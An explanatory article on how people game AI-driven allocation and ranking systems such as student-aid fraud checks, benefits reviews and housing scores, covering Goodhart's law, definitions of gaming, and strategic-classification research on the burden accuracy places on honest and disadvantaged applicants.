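# Gaming of deployed AI allocation and ranking systems, and graceful degradation as a design goal

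## Allocation and ranking systems and the ways they fail

Since 26 April 2026, the US Department of Education has screened every federal student aid application for identity fraud as the applicant fills it in, according to Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026). The screening is aimed at "ghost students". TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) describes how criminals enrol these students in colleges under stolen identities and keep them active with AI-written coursework until the aid arrives.

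An allocation system decides who receives a limited or conditional good, such as a benefit, a loan or an organ. A ranking system puts people, products or content in order, which distributes attention or income among them. The operator is the agency or company that runs the system and answers for its decisions. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) surveys how governments use such systems in criminal justice, education and benefits. Lenders also use them to score consumer credit. When a system hands out something people want, some of them will try to get it by gaming the system, which means changing what it measures without changing the quality behind the measurement. Operators now use AI to score applicants, and applicants can use it to produce convincing evidence with little effort.

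### From data to appeal

The system starts with data that the applicant supplies and records that the operator already holds. Fraudsters can exploit gaps in those records. TechSpot reports that the ghost-student rings preferred the identities of people who had gone straight from high school to work, because such people have no college record and the department has nothing to check the application against.

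The operator then needs a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality it cares about, because databases rarely record qualities such as need or honesty. Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that sets priorities for permanent housing by predicting which homeless people will cost public services most over the next year. High cost may well go with high need, but a young person who costs little now may suffer more over the long run, and the tool could rank that person too low. In their example from New York's fire department, analysts deciding which fire stations to close could not easily measure success at fighting fires, so they used the time between the alarm and the truck's arrival. Lieutenants recorded this time with stopwatches, and uncooperative firefighters fudged the numbers.

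A model combines the features into a score. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, in which each person has a true score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of dropping out of college, and the algorithm estimates it. Nobody sees the true score, so all later decisions depend on the estimate. How an operator presents scores can also mislead the people who use them. For one pretrial tool that Levy and colleagues cite, about 90% of defendants with the lowest risk score, 1, appeared in court, as did about 70% of those with the highest, 6. A judge who sees only a 1 and a 6 would probably expect a wider gap in appearance rates.

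The system then applies a threshold or an ordering. An operator can set the threshold as a fixed score, so that the number of people above it depends on who applies, or as a fixed share, so that the system always flags, say, the top 7%. The student-aid check has more than one threshold. Applicants at low or moderate risk notice no change, while a high-risk flag starts a live camera check with government-issued ID (Farrington, *FAFSA’s Real-Time Fraud Tool*, 2026). The system rejects forms from applicants at "highest risk" without offering them the camera check (Community College Daily, *ED’s plan to weed out fake student aid applications*, 2026).

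When places are scarce, an operator may serve people strictly in order of score. A coarser design treats everyone above a threshold as equal and chooses among them by lottery. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) discusses this design for child welfare agencies. The agency gives up fine distinctions of risk, but avoids the amplified differences between groups that a precise ranking produces under scarcity.

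The score may determine the decision automatically, or a member of staff may decide. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, to review, and has promised that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). That promise means less if staff tend to defer to the model even where they have discretion, a habit researchers call automation bias.

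Last comes appeal. A student whose form the aid check rejected can ask the college to verify the student's identity, and after a successful check the college can pay out. Colleges have no obligation to do anything about such rejections, though, as Community College Daily notes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) offers a scale for judging appeals:

| Grade | What the appeal is like |
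|---|---|
| 0 | Absent, or a formality |
| 1 | Exists, but the recipient carries the burden and the costs |
| 2 | Effective, and sanctions stop while the review runs |
| 3 | Effective, and the state bears the cost of its own errors |

For somebody who lives on the benefit, the step from 1 to 2 decides whether there is any income while the appeal runs.

### The two errors

An allocation system can grant a good to someone who isn't entitled to it or refuse someone who is. In a fraud check, wrongful refusal usually begins when the check marks an honest person as suspect. That person is *wrongly flagged*, or a false positive in statistical terms. With a given model, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so a stricter setting catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. The operator needs better information to reduce both errors at once.

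SNAP, the US food-aid programme, had a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, points out that this figure combines overpayments with underpayments and that most of the errors are unintentional. The rate excludes people whom a state wrongly turned away, because they receive no payment. Under a new federal law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits themselves. This gives them a reason to tighten their checks even where doing so drives away people who qualify.

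People can also be refused benefits when no score is wrong. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes SNAP applicants who were refused because they could not get an interview, so nobody judged the merits of their claims. In Britain, 23,000 families lost child benefit after records falsely showed that they had emigrated, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026).

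Some allocations have no correct answer. Levy and colleagues mention an algorithm that distributes food donations by aggregating the preferences of the people involved, where the only possible error is a departure from the rule that people agreed on. Bad outcomes can also occur when a system works as designed. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers for Covid-19 vaccines, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it had carried out the rules that the decision-makers chose.

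Even a perfect ranking has losers, whereas an entitlement test can, in principle, pass everyone who qualifies. A seller who climbs three places pushes three others down by one each, so an undeserved rise always harms someone else. The same is true of any allocation with a fixed supply, such as organs or seats in a class.

### Goodhart's law

Both errors get worse when people respond to the proxy. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be entirely real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

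*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard illustration. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so it would be a useful input to an admissions model trained on past pupils. Once parents learn that the number affects admission, they can fill an attic with unread books. These books show only that the parents know the admissions rule, whereas books in the old data were presumably a sign of a home where people read. The model could not have learned to discount books bought for show, because nobody in the training data had a reason to buy them.

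Goodhart later formalized the mechanism in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies a model that learns from clean data and then scores people who can manipulate their features at a known cost. In the simplest case, suppose that the score gives β points per unit of a feature, and that faking *a* units costs the applicant (*c*/2)*a*². The applicant keeps faking until the cost of one more unit equals the β points it would add, at *a* = β/*c*. This raises the score by β × β/*c* = β²/*c* above its honest value. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, the applicant fakes half a unit and gains one undeserved point. Halving the cost of faking doubles the inflation, and doubling the weight quadruples it. People therefore have the most reason to distort the features that got large weights because they were highly informative in the clean data.

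Automated text generation lowers *c*. A class at De Anza Community College in California required students to submit a homework assignment to prove they were real. Fortune (2025) reported that someone submitted the assignment, probably written with a chatbot's help, in the name of Wayne Chaw, who had taken coding classes there a decade earlier, and that thieves collected $1,395 of aid in his name. Homework was a tolerable test of whether a student was real as long as writing it took a person an evening.

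Manipulation is not the only way for a proxy to fail, and an operator who sees performance slipping should not assume cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scorers also means choosing those with the luckiest noise. This happens with perfectly honest applicants, and no choice of imperfect proxy avoids it.
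- *Extremal.* Selection reaches a range of values where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- *Causal.* The operator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who raises a pupil's recorded grade has taught the pupil nothing.
- *Adversarial.* Other people, with goals of their own, act on the proxy because they know that the operator relies on it.

Gaming belongs under the last heading, though it often works by making one of the others worse.

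The harm from selecting on a proxy depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical work on what happens as this selection becomes very strict. If extreme gaps are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal among those selected falls towards zero, and further selection is useless. If extreme gaps are more common still, the correlation turns negative, and stricter selection lowers the expected quality of those selected. Gaming seems a likely source of extreme gaps, since a determined cheat can push a feature far beyond its range among honest people. In a ranking, this would do the most harm at the very top, where the attention and income are.

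The law describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. A proxy can remain useful after it becomes public if faking it is about as hard as acquiring the real quality, and much of the research on gaming is a search for rules that make this true.

### What an adversary wants

An adversary is anyone who deliberately makes the system decide wrongly, either for undeserved gain or to worsen service for others. TechSpot reports that in the ghost-student prosecutions, one defendant's bank accounts received more than 700 fraudulent aid refunds, worth about $1.44 million. An adversary who wants to worsen service might file false complaints to have a rival's listing removed, or flood an office with requests so that nobody else gets an answer. This adversary may collect nothing, so a defence that only tracks payments would miss the attack.

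People who attack a system for gain can do the second kind of damage without intending to. The chancellor of the San José–Evergreen community colleges told ABC7 News that classes with 50 seats had waiting lists of more than 100 while fake students held places (*'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges*). Hayes (2026) reports in *'Ghost student' scammers are using AI to steal financial aid* that nearly a third of applications to California colleges in 2024 were fraudulent, and that staff had to sort through them to find the real students.

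Operators cannot count on stopping every attack, so it also matters how the system behaves while an attack is succeeding. A system degrades gracefully if, under faults or attack, it loses quality gradually and in a planned order while essential service continues, rather than suddenly paying everyone or no one.

### A benefits office in an ordinary week

An example shows how little room there can be before that question arises. A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week, of which 200, or 2%, are fraudulent. This rate is realistic. A ministerial answer of October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), put British benefit fraud at 2.2%, although that figure is a share of spending, not of claims. The office's model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Staff review every flagged claim and can handle 700 a week.

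| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 90% of 200 = 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 5% of 9,800 = 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged claims, 180 (about 27%) are fraudulent. Nearly three in four flagged claimants are honest, even though the model catches nine frauds in ten, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. Wrongly flagging a small share of the honest claimants therefore produces more flags than catching most of the frauds. A flag still raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 27%, while the chance among unflagged claims is only 20 in 9,330, or about 0.2%. A flag therefore justifies a second look at a claim but not a refusal.

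Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model sorts 180 + 9,310 = 9,490 claims correctly, or 94.9%. A model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, but every fraudulent claim would be paid.

The effect of a flag on a claimant depends on the review. If staff judge every flagged claim correctly, the office pays 20 fraudulent claims a week, refuses 180, and makes 490 honest claimants wait before it pays them. If the office refused every flagged claim automatically, those 490 would get nothing unless they appealed, and it would refuse 25,480 honest claims a year.

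The office keeps up because it needs to do 670 reviews a week and has capacity for 700. An extra 450 claims a week of the usual mix would use up the 30 spare reviews, and so would a rise in the share of honest claims flagged from 5% to a little over 5.3%.

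## What counts as gaming and who counts as an adversary

The benefits office in the example above sorts claims into honest and fraudulent ones, but much of what people do to influence a score is neither. Parents who buy books for show have not lied. A driver who takes back streets on New Year's Eve to avoid a police checkpoint may be sober. Whether an operator should treat such people as cheats depends partly on what counts as gaming, and writers on the subject define it differently.

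### Three definitions

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as getting an "unintended advantage" by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. This definition covers the unread books but excludes a false statement about income. Hardt and colleagues go beyond it when they test their method on review spammers on a Brazilian social network, some of whom post links to malware. The word "unintended" also makes the definition depend on what the operator had in mind, which outsiders often cannot know.

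In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) drop the requirement that gaming be honest. They define gaming as deliberately changing an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it estimates. If a health score is based on food purchases and a fitness tracker, someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to the dog is gaming it, but someone who takes up running is not. Their definition covers both the driver who avoids the checkpoint and the taxpayer who lies about income. It also covers obfuscation, the practice of feeding a system confusing information, often as a protest. In 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters. The users gained nothing for themselves, but their check-ins hid those of the real protesters.

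Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, gives almost the same definition in the *Law Gazette*, except that the person must be seeking a more favourable outcome. Her definition excludes the Standing Rock check-ins and anyone who enters false information purely to hurt somebody else.

| Conduct | Hardt and colleagues | Bambauer and Zarsky | Sinclair |
|---|---|---|---|
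| Buying books for show | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| Lying about income on a form | Not gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| False check-ins to confuse the police | Not gaming | Gaming | Not gaming |
| Getting fit to raise a health score | Not gaming | Not gaming | Not gaming |

Sinclair's version is probably the most useful to operators, because they need different defences against people who want the good being allocated than against people who want to break the system.

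### Where gaming stops

A change is a real improvement rather than gaming if it would still alter the decision when the operator could observe the quality directly. Running meets this test, but buying carrots and leaving them uneaten does not. Many cases are mixed. Bambauer and Zarsky say would-be home buyers are gaming when they use credit cards and pay them off just to build a credit history, since this doesn't make them more responsible. That is surely true of some buyers, but a person who pays every bill on time for two years may also pick up the habit.

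Fraud here means asserting something one knows to be false, though legal definitions vary and usually require more than a lie. A customer who puts their step tracker on a dog has lied if the wellness programme rewards "steps you walked", but has found a loophole if it rewards "steps your device recorded". Operators can therefore change which behaviour counts as fraud by wording their questions more carefully.

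An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model. Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, shows a slightly altered photograph of a macaw that still looks like a macaw but that a model classifies as a bookcase. We can tell whether the rule or the model is at fault by asking whether a person applying the same rule by hand would make the same mistake. A clerk who counted the books in the attic would get the same number as a computer, so the fault lies in the rule, and the school needs a better proxy. The macaw error comes from the model, because no clerk would take the macaw for a bookcase.

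The test for data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from, is whether the change will affect how the system judges other people later. Bambauer and Zarsky retell a scheme that Ryan Calo and colleagues imagined against a lender that learns from crowd ratings. The schemers poison the data by setting up a web page where people mark skateboarders as ideal borrowers. They then game the result by posting skateboarding photos of themselves and applying for loans. Ordinary gaming can have the same effect without anyone intending it if the operator retrains its model on gamed applications.

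Protest is the hardest to separate from gaming, because the two can look identical to the operator. One test is whether the person would be glad to see the rule scrapped. Parents who have bought the books want the school to keep counting them. Botto Bistro, a San Francisco restaurant, wanted the review site Yelp to remove its listing. When Yelp refused, Slee recounts, the restaurant asked its customers for absurd one-star reviews and tried to get the lowest rating on the site.

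None of these questions settles who is an adversary, because whether a decision is wrong depends on the system's purpose. Slee therefore separates the validity of an input from its effect on that purpose. Caseworkers on Ontario's welfare system sometimes entered false data because a required field did not apply to the client, or because the software's answer went against their professional judgement. Their inputs were invalid, but if their judgement was sound, the decisions were right. True inputs can also lead to wrong decisions. If weak job candidates can get a degree as easily as strong ones, an employer who filters on degrees can no longer tell them apart, even though every certificate is genuine. An operator who checked only for false entries would flag the caseworkers' data but would not detect that the degree filter had stopped working.

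### Is a gamed benefit undeserved?

The moral case against gaming rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. The rule tracks desert or need, so the people who meet it honestly are the ones who ought to get the good.
2. This person lacks the desert or need.
3. This person knowingly caused the system to treat them as if they had it.

The first two are enough to make the benefit undeserved, and the third adds blame. If a clerk overpays a claimant by mistake, the claimant is not entitled to the extra money but has done nothing wrong. The operator may have grounds to recover the money, but none to punish the claimant.

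The argument depends mostly on the first premise, because the usual evidence for the second is that the rule would have turned the person down. If the rule is bad at finding need, this evidence is weak, and someone who games the rule may only be getting what a better one would have given them. If the rule tracks nothing of moral importance, nobody deserves the good more than anyone else, including the people who qualified honestly.

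Gaming can still be unfair when the first premise fails. Nobody deserves to win a lottery, but a player who slips extra tickets into the drum wrongs the other players. In the same way, other applicants may still be treated unfairly even though the operator can no longer complain that people who game the system get what they don't deserve.

Sinclair suggests that an algorithm that is very easy to manipulate is probably not very good at assessing quality. The books are a counterexample because they are easy to fake but were informative at first. In their case, the argument about desert also can't show that any particular child's place is undeserved. Its first premise held roughly, at least until the rule became known. We don't know whether the second holds, because some of those children would have done well at the school and the purchase is no evidence either way. The third is true of the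 parents but not of the child, who gets the place.

A better objection to what the parents did is that they spoiled a useful measure and disadvantaged children whose families did not know the rule or could not afford the books. Bambauer and Zarsky expect richer and better-educated people to be better at gaming in general, since it takes information, time and money. They also assume, without offering data, that people are quicker to call gaming "cheating" when the poor do it.

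### Coaching for a housing score

Many American communities have used a survey called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, to decide which homeless people get housing. Staff ask clients roughly 35 questions about health, risks and housing history, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. Los Angeles used to rank people for permanent supportive housing, an affordable home with case management, if they scored 8 or more (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*). Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when they matched people to housing, so a few extra points could matter a great deal.

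*A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System* (Brown, Fyall and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews and focus groups with 18 tenants, 27 staff and 11 policy leaders in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Staff and tenants said that some assessors coached clients towards a high score. Some assessors also repeated the survey with the same client until the score was high enough for priority. One tenant learned from an assessor that a score of 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing, and admitted to answering with that in mind. Others knew that a high score would help them but did not exaggerate. In Los Angeles, three of the 13 policymakers interviewed by Johnston and colleagues mentioned inflated scores. These interviews are good evidence that coaching happens, but they can't show how common it is.

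Some of what people call coaching is not gaming. Many clients understate their troubles. Brown and colleagues heard that some were undocumented immigrants who feared deportation, some had been raised not to tell strangers about such things, and some were asked about drug use inside a clean-and-sober shelter. A caseworker who persuades such a client to answer fully makes the score higher and more accurate, whereas one who suggests symptoms the client doesn't have is helping the client lie.

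Repeating the survey is harder to classify, because every answer may be sincere. Suppose a client's answers vary from day to day and reach the priority score 30% of the time. If a caseworker gives the survey four times and keeps the highest score, the client's chance of reaching priority rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, assuming the attempts are independent. The client's need has not changed.

The first premise of the argument about desert is weak here. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the survey's creators have repeatedly said that they did not intend it for matching people to housing. A staff member in King County described a 70-year-old veteran with an amputated limb and a substance use disorder who "consistently scored a nine". A caseworker who raised that score might well have brought the decision closer to the system's purpose, as the Ontario caseworkers did. Koumoundouros,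 Petry and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 service-provider staff in Los Angeles for *Playing God*, and the staff described struggling with how to make scores reflect their clients' real vulnerability.

But when a coached client gets a housing unit, someone else goes without, quite likely a person with no caseworker to coach them. In January 2024 Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. Brown and colleagues found no procedure to give everyone the same chance of reassessment, and participants thought that people with the fewest links to services lost out. One participant said the only people who hadn't worked out how to game the survey were probably the ones who should have come first.

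Before standard scoring, one alternative was to give caseworkers and others complete discretion over who got housing (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2022). Coaching restores some of that discretion but hides it. A caseworker who coaches a client faces a conflict between loyalty to one person and fairness to everyone else waiting, as does a doctor who exaggerates a patient's illness to move the patient up a transplant list.

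King County stopped using the survey in March 2022. Los Angeles still uses the score as a factor in eligibility but no longer ranks people by it, so extra points can help someone cross a threshold but bring no benefit beyond it.

### Pushing back against a harmful system

Some writers defend manipulation when the system itself does harm. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2020) propose Protective Optimization Technologies, tools that let affected people counter a system's harms without the operator's cooperation. Their two case studies cover credit scoring and navigation apps that worsen congestion by sending drivers on shortcuts.

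They argue that even a well-meaning operator will leave some harms in place. An operator may pick its settings to serve both its own interests and a measure of social benefit, but that measure will be incomplete because the operator doesn't know everyone's needs and may know nothing about people who never use the system. If *B* is the true social benefit, θ\* the settings the operator picks, and θ° the settings it would pick with full knowledge, then its ignorance changes social benefit by Δ*B* = *B*(θ\*) − *B*(θ°), which is negative when people are left worse off.

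For one class of utility functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that the loss grows roughly with the square of a small error in the measure. Very small errors therefore do almost no harm, so the result supports intervention mainly against operators who have got something badly wrong or who don't care about the benefit to others.

Algorithmic collective action extends the idea to groups, whose members coordinate their behaviour or their data to change what a system decides or learns. For example, delivery couriers might agree to decline every job below a certain fee so that the app's pricing system raises its offers. Some of them would accept less if they were acting alone, so their refusals are misleading evidence of what each courier would accept. But the couriers have said nothing false, and they really are refusing the work.

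The argument about what people deserve hardly applies to the couriers, because a pricing rule like this tracks the least that people will work for, not what they deserve. A courier who declines offers alone will probably change nothing and may lose by it. Slee notes, for example, that Uber drivers could earn bonuses that depended on a high acceptance rate. Couriers who decline together are bargaining, and people will probably judge this as they judge strikes.

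The main objection to all such defences is that gaming often harms other applicants rather than the operator. Kulynych and colleagues partly concede this when they say that a tool that cannot remove a harm may shift it away from the affected users, since the harm then falls on someone else. Cars that leave one street may fill the next, and a lender that loses money on manipulated scores may charge other borrowers more. If the couriers succeed, customers pay more or wait longer, and some couriers may find less work, but nobody loses a home as a result.

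The reply is therefore strongest where supply is fixed and the loser is worse off than the winner. It is also stronger when people have to pay for help with gaming. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe gaming sold as a service as essentially a "pay-to-win feature". Bambauer and Zarsky value gaming as a way for people to keep some control over how others judge them, but they warn that scores can end up reflecting little besides willingness to game. When that happens, people who resist the system by gaming it harm those who refuse to or can't.

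### Operators who police conduct

An operator that wants to keep its scores accurate will be tempted to make rules about how people may respond to them. Slee calls these rules "guardrails" and argues that they are unavoidable, because algorithms that classify people generally stop working as designed once people follow their incentives. The operator then governs people's behaviour as well as scoring them. Slee's argument seems too strong as a general claim. As Sinclair points out, people cannot change their height, and few will submit a forged degree to an employer who checks. But the argument fits systems that rely on behaviour or self-reports.

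YouTube's recommendation system gave millions of views to makers of bizarre and sometimes violent videos for children. After an essay about the videos went viral, YouTube removed channels under its community guidelines. One owner, Johnny Tanner, could not find out why his was removed. Another, Davey Orgill, who had left a job to make superhero parodies, complained that YouTube's own algorithm had promoted such content for a year. Slee doesn't accept that these people were hacking the system, since they were responding to what it rewarded.

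An operator can also choose when to enforce its rules. According to Slee, Airbnb presented itself as a community of people who occasionally share their own homes, but did nothing to stop hosts from running many listings. When New York threatened restrictions, Airbnb expelled a thousand of them.

People who never sought any advantage can come under suspicion too. During a trial of facial recognition in London, police fined a man who had covered his face and objected to their questions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, contact with social services can raise a family's predicted risk of child abuse, and some families feel they have to stay away from services that might help them. If the county came to treat this avoidance as a warning sign, it would penalise families whether or not they sought help. Slee doubts that market forces will correct operators' incentives, and suggests that legislators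 revisit Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from much of the responsibility for what their users post.

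## How people respond to a scoring rule and who bears the cost

An operator can predict how people will respond to a rule and choose one that still works after they do, instead of policing their response. Strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and adapt to it, treats this as a game between the operator and the people it judges. The standard model comes from Hardt and colleagues, who also supplied the example of the school that counts books. In their model, an operator can recover much of the accuracy lost to gaming. Researchers have since found that the burden of this approach often falls on honest people, especially those who find it hard to change the features the rule measures.

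### The model

The operator moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features *x* then decides whether to change them. Changing them to *x*′ costs *c*(*x*, *x*′), in the same units as the outcome, and the person picks the *x*′ that maximises

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

The operator sees the changed features *x*′, but it succeeds when its decision matches the correct one for the original features *x*, because buying books doesn't make a child a better pupil.

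A person whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change their features. A person whom it rejects gets −1 by keeping their features and 1 − *c* by changing them to the accepted features that are easiest to reach, so changing is better only if *c* is less than 2.

Suppose that pupils qualify for a school if they start with more than 100 books at home, that a book costs 0.04, and that admission is worth 2 to a family. Fifty books cost 2, so a family will buy at most 49 to get a child in. If the school accepts anyone with at least 100 books, every pupil who started with more than 50 gets in. The school can correct this by raising the threshold to 150. A pupil with 100 books would need 50 more and stays out, while a pupil with 101 needs 49 and pays 1.96. The school then admits everyone who qualifies and nobody else.

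Its decisions are all correct again, but qualified pupils with 101 to 149 books have to buy up to 49 more that nobody will read. At the old threshold they would have got in without buying any.

### Finding the best rule

The cost of acquiring books is what Hardt and colleagues call separable, *c*(*x*, *x*′) = max{0, *c*₂(*x*′) − *c*₁(*x*)}. Roughly, every set of features has a price, and a person pays the difference between the price of the new features and the value of the old ones. A person who can afford one set of features can therefore afford any other at the same price. The operator gains nothing by accepting one and rejecting the other, because people would move to the one it accepts, so it only has to choose a cut-off price. The algorithm takes labelled examples, calculates the highest price each could reach by spending 2, tries each of these prices as the cut-off, and keeps the one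 that makes the fewest errors.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this rule will almost certainly come as close as the operator likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve when people respond this way. The data and computing time it needs grow only polynomially. The result holds even when the correct decisions follow a pattern too intricate to learn efficiently if people did not respond to the rule, because their responses blur the pattern's fine detail. But if the money or effort needed to change a feature has little to do with the quality the operator cares about, even the best rule may be poor.

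The method extends to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. For costs in general, finding a rule very close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. This is true even if the operator knows the correct decision for every person. Accepting one set of features attracts everyone who can reach it at low cost, qualified or not, so the operator can't decide about each set separately.

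Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and assigned a cost to changing each one. Changing the number of words costs a spammer little, but removing a link costs ten times as much in their formula, because spam without its link earns less. They compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming. They also deliberately made the algorithm's cost estimates wrong by adding noise to the coefficients and giving the true cost a component that the algorithm left out.

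The algorithm still beat the standard classifier when only a small amount of gaming occurred, and a blend of the two was more accurate over a wide range of settings. However, the test calculated spammers' responses from the cost formula, whose coefficients Hardt and colleagues call "rather arbitrary", and didn't observe real spammers. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but it doesn't show whether spammers behave as the model predicts.

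### What accuracy costs the people who qualify

The unread books are an example of *social burden*, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines as the minimum that each truly qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people. At a threshold of 100 books, the burden is zero. If qualified pupils are spread evenly from 101 to 200 books, raising the threshold to 150 raises the burden to 0.49 units, about a quarter of the 2 units that acceptance is worth.

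Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general if it takes more money or effort to look more likely to qualify, and none to look less likely. Every rule is then equivalent to a cut-off on the probability that a person qualifies. Any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the cut-off set without accounting for gaming also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule, which earlier researchers had recommended, imposes the highest burden of any cut-off worth considering.

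An operator can choose a rule between strict and lenient. Milli and colleagues give the example of an organisation distributing aid after a disaster. A strict rule would be cruel because people in need may find it very hard to change their features, but a lenient one would let people who game it take scarce aid. They also suggest dropping a feature when it is expensive for applicants and adds little accuracy, such as the score on a university entrance test that costs hundreds of dollars to take and submit.

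More recent evidence suggests that the trade-off is less strict in practice. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found the highest social burden at middling accuracy and consistently lower burdens among high-accuracy models. Models with similar accuracy could also impose very different burdens. These results are consistent with the theorem, because real features probably don't satisfy its condition on costs. An operator who has found an accurate model should therefore measure its social burden and look for an equally accurate model with a lower one.

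### When one group pays more

Suppose a second group of pupils, from poorer families, effectively pays 0.08 a book. These families will buy at most 24 books. At a threshold of 150, the school rejects their qualified children who start with 101 to 125 books. Lowering the threshold to 125 admits all of these children, but also admits unqualified pupils from the richer group.

| Threshold | Unqualified richer pupils who get in | Qualified poorer pupils who stay out | Burden on richer group | Burden on poorer group |
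|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 76–100 books | None | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 140 | 91–100 books | 101–115 books | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 150 | None | 101–125 books | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The burdens are again calculated on the assumption that qualified pupils in each group are spread evenly from 101 to 200 books. They include what a rejected pupil would have had to spend.

This pattern is the main result of *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018). When one group has higher costs, a rational operator's only errors are wrongly accepting some members of the low-cost group and wrongly rejecting some members of the high-cost group. Thresholds below 125 or above 150 would only add errors. With a separate threshold for each group, the operator would judge everyone correctly, but operators can rarely apply different rules to different groups, particularly legally protected ones.

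Every threshold in the table misjudges a span of 25 book counts. If both groups have the same number of pupils at each count, a school that minimises errors has no reason to prefer one threshold to another, though the choice decides whether the errors fall on poorer children. Hu and colleagues show that the operator may have a preference when costs aren't linear. If the spread is again even and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the operator picks the lenient end of the range when each further unit of change costs less than the last, and the strict end when each costs more.

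In the table, the gap in burden also widens as the threshold rises. Milli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever qualified people in the two groups have the same features but one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. It can also happen with equal costs if qualified members of one group tend to have features that score lower. For example, an employer might treat grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness and so underrate careful applicants who are not native speakers.

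Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 American credit scores that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender who raises the required score to guard against gaming therefore asks more of creditworthy black applicants. The study did not measure how large this extra burden is, because it assumed a cost for raising a score by one point.

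Hu and colleagues construct a case in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group, one possible remedy, makes both groups worse off. Features run from 0 to 1, and acceptance is worth 1. Members of the disadvantaged group qualify at 0.3, and members of the other group at 0.4. Without a subsidy, the operator's best threshold is 0.398, which accepts exactly the qualified members of the disadvantaged group, along with some unqualified members of the other group.

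The operator then offers to pay about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs. Because its members can now raise their features further, a stricter threshold excludes fewer of them than before, and the operator raises the threshold to 0.546. Qualified members with features between 0.3 and 0.348 lose their places. A member at 0.35 still gets in, but pays 0.99 after the subsidy, up from 0.47. Members of the other group lose places or pay more, and only the operator gains. Subsidies don't always have this effect, and an operator can prevent it by keeping the old threshold.

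Standard fairness rules don't solve the problem either. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that a classifier can accept the same share of each group and still leave the disadvantaged group with higher manipulation costs. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) reports that accepting the same share of each group's *qualified* members doesn't guarantee a small gap in burden. For example, a school might reject one in five qualified pupils from each group, but one group's rejected pupils might be two books short of the cutoff while the other's are 40 short. Keswani and Celis limited the gap in manipulation costs when training the classifier, which lowered the minority group's costs on credit and income data.

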